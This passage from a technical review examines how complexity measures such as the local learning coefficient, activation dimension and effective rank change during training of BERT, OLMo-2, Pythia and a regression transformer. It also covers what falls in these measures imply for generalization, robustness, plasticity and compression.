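Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues later applied similar ideas to a realistic language model in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). They trained BERT-Base, a 12-layer transformer that learns to fill in hidden words, from three random seeds. During a steep drop in the loss, some attention heads began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

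The researchers estimated the dimension of the model's activations from the distances between each text's vector and its two nearest neighbours among the other texts' vectors. Each vector was taken at the special marker that opens the text. If the points fill a d-dimensional space evenly, the second neighbour is more than t times as far away as the first with probability t^(−d). The median ratio of the two distances is therefore 1.41 in two dimensions but only 1.04 in twenty.

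The dimension declined for most of training. It fell especially steeply just before the grammatical heads appeared, then rose until the model's grammatical judgements improved, and then declined again. A second measure, an approximation of Fisher information, also spiked between these two events and then slowly decreased. But the overall size of the weights, a third common measure of complexity, rose throughout training, so whether BERT became simpler late in training depends on the measure.

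The estimated dimension and the LLC are both exponents that describe how fast a volume grows, but the dimension describes a cloud of activations, while the LLC describes a set of low-loss parameters. In the example with two paths, the flattened cloud would look nearly one-dimensional once the gaps between neighbouring points exceeded the cloud's thickness, but the LLC would still be 1.

The Fisher measure could move in the opposite direction to the estimated LLC. It was calculated as the squared length of the loss gradient, so it shows how steep the loss is at a checkpoint. A steeper slope lowers the estimated LLC. If a real slope caused the spike in BERT, it would have lowered an LLC estimate while the Fisher measure indicated rising complexity.

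The order of events in BERT is loosely similar to that in stages LM3 and LM4, where the estimated LLC falls as previous-token heads form and then rises as induction heads form. In BERT, though, the dimension falls before the new heads form, and the loss drops steeply while they are forming.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also intervened in training, which few studies of late simplification do, by adding a penalty on attention between grammatically related words. The penalty largely prevented the grammatical heads from forming. After 100,000 steps, the penalized model had 67% accuracy on the grammar test and a loss of 2.02, compared with 74% and 1.77 for ordinary training. Applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps gave a slightly lower loss than ordinary training, 1.75, but this advantage faded in longer runs. The experiment is good evidence that the heads matter for grammar but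 weaker evidence about complexity, because the penalty acted on attention and not on the dimension of the activations. Estimating the LLC with and without the penalty would show whether forming such heads changes it.

Much larger models go through a more regular sequence. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied checkpoints from two openly released model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They collected the final-layer vector at the last token of each of about 10,000 texts and computed the effective rank of these vectors, the measure used in the two-path example. They also fitted a power law to the variances along different directions. If the i-th largest variance is proportional to i^(−α), a larger α means the first few directions hold more of the total variance.

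| Phase of pretraining | Effective rank | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, while the learning rate rises | falls quickly | produces repetitive text that ignores context |
| Expansion | grows two- to threefold | matches the frequencies of short phrases more and more closely |
| Compression | falls | answers many more factual questions |

The loss fell almost steadily through all three phases, so the loss curve would not have revealed them. The phases also appeared in intermediate layers. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model may have gone through further expansion and compression later on. After this first stage of training, the effective rank of an 8-billion-parameter model rose while the model learned from example answers and human preferences, then fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

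A model with a low effective rank can still use directions with little variance. Keeping only the 10 directions with the most variance in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model reduced its accuracy on a science quiz from 97.0% to 15.5%. Removing only those 10 left accuracy at 96.6%. The directions with less variance carried nearly everything the model needed for the quiz, just as the second path in the example still carried x₂ with a hundredth of the variance. Weights used for such directions still affect the loss and count towards the LLC.

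The researchers reproduced the phases in a small linear model that assigns inputs to classes. Common classes separate first, and the vectors then spread out as the model becomes more confident about those classes. The model learns the rare classes later. Strong directions grow faster than weak ones, so they gain most of the new variance. For example, if two variances grow from 2 and 1 to 8 and 2, the effective rank falls from 1.89 to 1.65. This kind of compression doesn't require anything in the network to shrink, unlike the collapse of gains in the regression model.

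The compression phase in this small model needed common and rare classes, fewer dimensions than classes, and a cross-entropy loss. When squared error replaced cross-entropy, the effective rank rose and then levelled off. The regression transformer was trained with squared error to predict a single number, so this mechanism is unlikely to explain LR3 and LR4. It could occur in the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, which has a cross-entropy loss, a vocabulary of common and rare tokens, and fewer dimensions than tokens. Measuring the effective rank of its activations throughout LM3 would show whether they compress while the estimated LLC falls.

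In the regression model, activations lose a direction when the embedding collapses, but this happens mostly in LR2, before the estimated LLC falls. Researchers could look for a closer match by computing the effective rank at existing checkpoints from LR3 and LR4. Local complexity would need to be adapted, because a transformer with layer normalization is not piecewise linear, even with ReLU.

The table compares these results with LR3 and LR4. A dash means that the regularizer was not part of the comparison.

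| Study | What is measured | Model | Regularizer | Loss during the simplification | LLC estimated on the same run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues, LR3 and LR4 | parameters: estimated LLC | regression transformer | none | improves by 0.07 and 0.05 | yes |
| Humayun and colleagues | function: bends near the data | image classifiers and small transformers | none, or weight decay of 0.01 for digits | training data usually already fitted | none reported |
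| Patel and Montúfar | function: expected density of bends | ReLU network, 1,000 digits | weight decay, varied in some runs | training loss already near zero | none reported |
| Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby | activations: information about the input | small tanh network | – | most of the error already removed | none reported |
| de Mello Koch and Ghosh | activations: information about the input | two-layer transformer | none | training error near zero, test error falls | none reported |
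| Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues | activations: dimension; parameters: gradient and weight size | BERT-Base | – | keeps falling, with one steep drop | none reported |
| Li, Agrawal and colleagues | activations: effective rank | OLMo-2 and Pythia | – | falls almost steadily | none reported |

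## What does a fall imply for generalization, robustness and later learning?

A fall in the LLC implies very little about how well a network will do on ordinary data. In theory, a simpler network should make slightly smaller errors on new examples, but for the regression model this gain would be thousands of times smaller than the improvement Hoogland and colleagues measured. The model also became less robust to large inputs as its estimated LLC fell. The weights that collapse during a fall might also make later learning harder, but the evidence is indirect.

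### A very small gain in theory

The free energy connects the LLC to generalization. A Bayesian learner predicts by averaging over all parameter settings in proportion to their posterior probability. Its expected loss on the next sample equals the amount by which that sample raises the expected free energy. The free energy is roughly nℓ(w*) + λ log n, so going from n samples to n + 1 raises it by

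ℓ(w*) + λ[log(n + 1) − log n] ≈ ℓ(w*) + λ/n.

The first term is the lowest loss in the region, and the second is the extra loss from having seen only n samples. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) also gives λ/n as the leading term of the generalization error.

The regression model's estimated LLC fell by 44 during LR4. With a million samples, this would lower the expected loss by 44/1,000,000, or about 0.00004 nats (natural-log units). The model's loss is a squared error, and with a noise variance of 0.125, one nat corresponds to 0.25 units of squared error, so the reduction would be about 0.00001. The measured loss fell by 0.05 in the same stage.

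This calculation assumes the estimated fall is accurate, which is risky. Urdshals and colleagues got LLC estimates in the hundreds for language models with millions to billions of weights, and consider such values unrealistic. The true fall in the regression model could be much larger than 44, or it could be zero if only the curvature changed.

We can still put an upper bound on the possible gain from lower complexity without relying on any LLC estimate. The LLC cannot exceed half the number of parameters, which is about 25,900 for this model. The model had seen 32 million sequences by the start of LR4, so λ/n was at most 0.0008 nats, or 0.0002 in squared error. Even a fall from the highest possible LLC to zero would explain less than 1% of the improvement in LR4. If the theory applies here, almost all of the improvement in loss came from a better fit rather than lower complexity.

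A fall could matter more when data are scarce. With the 3,830 training pairs that Nanda and colleagues used for modular addition, lowering the LLC by 44 would reduce the predicted loss by about 0.011 nats. But the formula describes a Bayesian average in the limit of many samples, whereas a trained network is a single setting of the weights. It also covers only the average loss on the training distribution, so it can't be used to predict behavior on inputs that are rare in that distribution.

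### Worse on large inputs, better on unusual tasks

On typical sequences, the regression model kept improving slightly during LR3 and LR4. Hoogland and colleagues split its in-context learning into two parts. Over the first four inputs, the model mainly works out the task, and over the next four it can only refine its answer. Learning over the later four inputs stopped improving at about step 23,000, in the middle of LR2, while learning over the first four improved throughout training. The gains during the falls therefore probably came from better use of the first few input-output pairs.

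To test the model on unusual data, the researchers multiplied the variance of the inputs by a factor s and, separately, did the same to the task vectors. The results for large inputs changed several times during training.

| Training steps | Stage | Behaviour on large inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–4,000 | LR2 | predictions shrink rapidly |
| 4,000–23,000 | LR2 | performance recovers for s below about 32 |
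| 23,000–80,000 | LR2 and LR3 | predictions for s above about 32 move closer to zero |
| 75,000–130,000 | LR3 and the very start of LR4 | predictions for extreme inputs move away from zero, and performance worsens for s above about 3 |
| 320,000–500,000 | LR5 | little change |

By contrast, the model improved steadily on unusual tasks after step 23,000. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* summarizes these results as a drop in performance on rare tasks of high magnitude, but the measurements show the drop on large inputs.

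Large outputs alone cannot be the cause, because a large task vector produces outputs just as large as large inputs do. One difference is that large inputs also make the token from which the model predicts large. This token is much larger than the positional vector added to it, and layer normalization then removes most of the information about the token's size. This might explain why large inputs are hard, but not why the model got worse at them during LR3.

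Training did almost nothing to keep the model accurate on such inputs, because a training sequence as extreme as a typical one at s = 3 should occur about once in 39 million, or about three times in the whole run. If s multiplied the inputs themselves instead of their variance, as the researchers' division of the loss by s² suggests, such sequences would be far rarer.

The size of the fall in the estimated LLC also gives little indication of how much robustness the model lost. Hoogland and colleagues describe the decline in robustness as part of both LR3 and LR4, but their detailed timeline puts the clear worsening almost entirely in LR3, when the estimated LLC fell by only 12. Most of the much larger fall in LR4 came after that worsening.

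### Does a fall close a window for learning?

The larger regression transformers raise the question of whether collapse makes further learning harder. Models trained on roughly 256 tasks or more kept using ridge regression until the end of training, although memorizing their tasks gives a lower loss. By analogy with Bayesian inference, every model trained on a fixed set of tasks should eventually switch from ridge regression to memorizing.

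As the number of tasks grows, the turn towards memorization comes later, and it stops happening at about the point where it would coincide with the late downturn in the estimated LLC. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* suggests that models that never make this turn may have missed a brief period in which they could change easily. The weights that collapse during the downturn might make further development difficult.

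The researchers call this match very rough and offer other explanations. The network may be too small to memorize so many tasks, which fits their finding that smaller networks stopped memorizing at slightly lower numbers of tasks. The models may also have needed more training, although the last ones to turn towards memorization did so long before training ended. For some numbers of tasks, the turn towards memorization began near or during the downturn, so collapse does not stop development immediately.

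Collapse could plausibly prevent later learning, because training cannot revive a coordinate whose gain, bias and outgoing weights are all zero. It can revive one that has lost only its gain. A weight that doesn't affect the loss on the old data may still affect the loss on new data, so it could provide spare capacity for learning. The LLC doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

Experiments show that long training can gradually reduce a language model's ability to learn from new data, a problem called loss of plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million non-embedding parameters on eight languages in turn. They used 5 billion tokens of each language, then repeated the sequence with fresh text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on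 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell.

At first, experience with other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model got slower at learning it. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million parameters. Adding parameters delayed the decline but did not prevent it, and the delay grew less than proportionally with model size. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found evidence of plasticity loss when the mixture of languages stayed the same throughout training, a setup closer to that of the regression runs.

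Some changes that accompanied the decline resemble collapse, including inactive units and attention heads with collapsed patterns. But the weights also grew, and larger weights can slow learning without any collapse, since a step of the same size changes them proportionally less. The researchers found no single measure that diagnosed the problem.

Counting inactive units is also an unreliable way to measure plasticity. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) cites earlier findings that support this, and an argument that several independent causes can reduce plasticity. In one image-classification experiment in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025), the number of inactive neurons fell during training, partly because the growing set of classes supplied more inputs that could activate them. Normalization usually helps. *Barriers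 for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) reports that it reduces the number of inactive and duplicated units. It would be surprising, though possible, for the collapse of layer-norm gains to cause the same kind of problem.

Results on weight decay suggest that pushing a network towards simplicity can make it easier to retrain. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained language models with different amounts of weight decay and then fine-tuned them on new tasks. The table shows which of these amounts worked best for the original training loss and for reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

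| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best weight decay for original loss | Best weight decay after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the best fine-tuned model came from a higher weight decay than the one that gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning. This counts against the idea that any push towards simplicity makes a network rigid. It is weaker evidence about falls in the LLC, because weight decay also stops weights from growing and changes the effective size of training steps. Han and colleagues measured other effects of weight decay, such as more regular attention matrices and less overfitting.

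A direct test would train two regression checkpoints, from steps 40,000 and 320,000, on the same new data with a fresh optimizer and the same learning rate. If the later checkpoint learned more slowly, a third run could start from it with the collapsed gains reset to small nonzero values. Faster learning in that run would suggest that the collapsed gains were partly responsible for the slower learning.

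### Is a network easier to compress after a fall?

A network with a lower LLC needs less precise weights, so it should be easier to compress. One common method is quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. For a network with d weights and a tolerance of ε for the increase in loss, Urdshals and colleagues derive a rough formula for the number of bits needed per weight:

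(λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

They tested the connection on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using checkpoints from steps 2,000 to 90,000. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. They also tried cruder ways of simplifying or disturbing the weights.

| Method | Result as the estimated LLC rises |
|---|---|
| Quantization | model needs more values; nearly a straight line over much of training |
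| Replacing weight matrices with lower-rank versions | model mostly needs more parameters; levels off late in the largest model |
| Adding noise in proportion to each weight | model mostly tolerates less noise |
| Adding equally strong noise to all weights | no simple pattern |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining for 1,000 steps | curves too irregular to compare |

The linear fits for quantization have an R² of at least 0.98, although they leave out some checkpoints. But the estimated LLC rose smoothly during training in all but the smallest models, so anything else that grew steadily would also have correlated with it. A model whose estimated LLC falls would provide a better test, because compressibility would have to change direction at the same time for the relationship to hold.

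The formula also fails to predict the actual number of bits. For an LLC of 500, 6.9 billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5, it gives about 0.00000007 bits per weight, while rounding each weight to one of two values already takes one bit. The LLC estimates may be much too low, and the formula leaves out constants. The results support the ordering of checkpoints by complexity but not the complexity values themselves.

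Curvature could also explain the agreement. Rounding moves each weight a finite distance, as SGLD does. The Pythia estimates used γ = 300 and nβ = 30, so directions with curvature well below 10 contributed little to them. A general drop in curvature could therefore lower the estimated LLC and make quantization easier without changing the true LLC.

Layer-norm gains complicate the comparison further. Before compressing the Pythia models, Urdshals and colleagues merged each gain into the weights it multiplies. Suppose a gain multiplies N weights and its coordinate carries a signal that no other coordinate carries. If the gain goes to zero in the original network, the LLC contribution of these parameters can fall from N/2 to 1/2. In the merged network, the N weights become zero but the loss still constrains each of them, so they contribute N/2 as before. The merged network is easier to store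 because it has more zeros, even though its LLC has not fallen.

In the regression model, researchers could merge the gains into the next layer at the saved checkpoints and estimate the LLC again. If the fall largely disappeared, it would have depended on keeping the gains as separate parameters.

Other measures of compressibility can move in the opposite direction to the LLC. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) rounds the weights and estimates the complexity of the simplest program that could generate the resulting bits. In networks with up to a billion parameters, this measure fell as the networks learned and generalized, and rose when they overfitted. In most Pythia models, by contrast, the estimated LLC rose during learning.

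### What a fall is worth as a warning

The LLC is useful for monitoring because researchers can estimate it without knowing how a network works. Hoogland and colleagues contrast it with progress measures that require knowing a particular circuit, such as the restricted and excluded losses for modular addition. Their regression model is a good example, because the estimate fell in LR3 and LR4 while the loss was almost flat.

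A fall in the LLC estimate alone doesn't show what changed in the model or whether the change is desirable. The estimate fell when networks generalized in grokking, when the regression model became fragile, and when larger regression transformers were shifting towards memorization. It also fell while the language model was forming previous-token heads.

Circuit-based measures are much more specific. In the language model, Hoogland and colleagues measured how strongly one head's output contributes to where another head attends. This score showed that the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together in LM2, before their attention patterns or the model's predictions changed noticeably. The LLC curve did not show this change separately. But the researchers knew which heads to examine because they already understood induction circuits, and the score would not have revealed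 an unfamiliar mechanism.

Important changes can also occur away from the stage boundaries in the LLC curve. Performance on large inputs began to worsen at around step 75,000, in the middle of LR3. Conversely, LM5 and LR5 are stages on the curve, although the researchers found no significant change in the models during them.

The estimate would have been slow to give a warning during training. Because the estimates are noisy, a fall needs to reach about 12 to stand out at two standard deviations. At LR3's average rate, the fall would have reached that size at about step 123,000, when the decline on large inputs was nearly over. Reusing the same random seed and combining several checkpoints could speed up detection, but the smoothed curve and its plateaus are easiest to identify after training.

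Another limitation is that estimating the LLC takes a lot of compute. Estimating it at every checkpoint took about 200 GPU-hours for the small two-layer language model. For the largest Pythia model, a single estimate took about 3.5 hours on one high-end GPU, even with only four chains of 100 steps. Testing the regression model on scaled inputs takes far less compute and would have shown the decline as it happened, but only if someone had thought to include that test.
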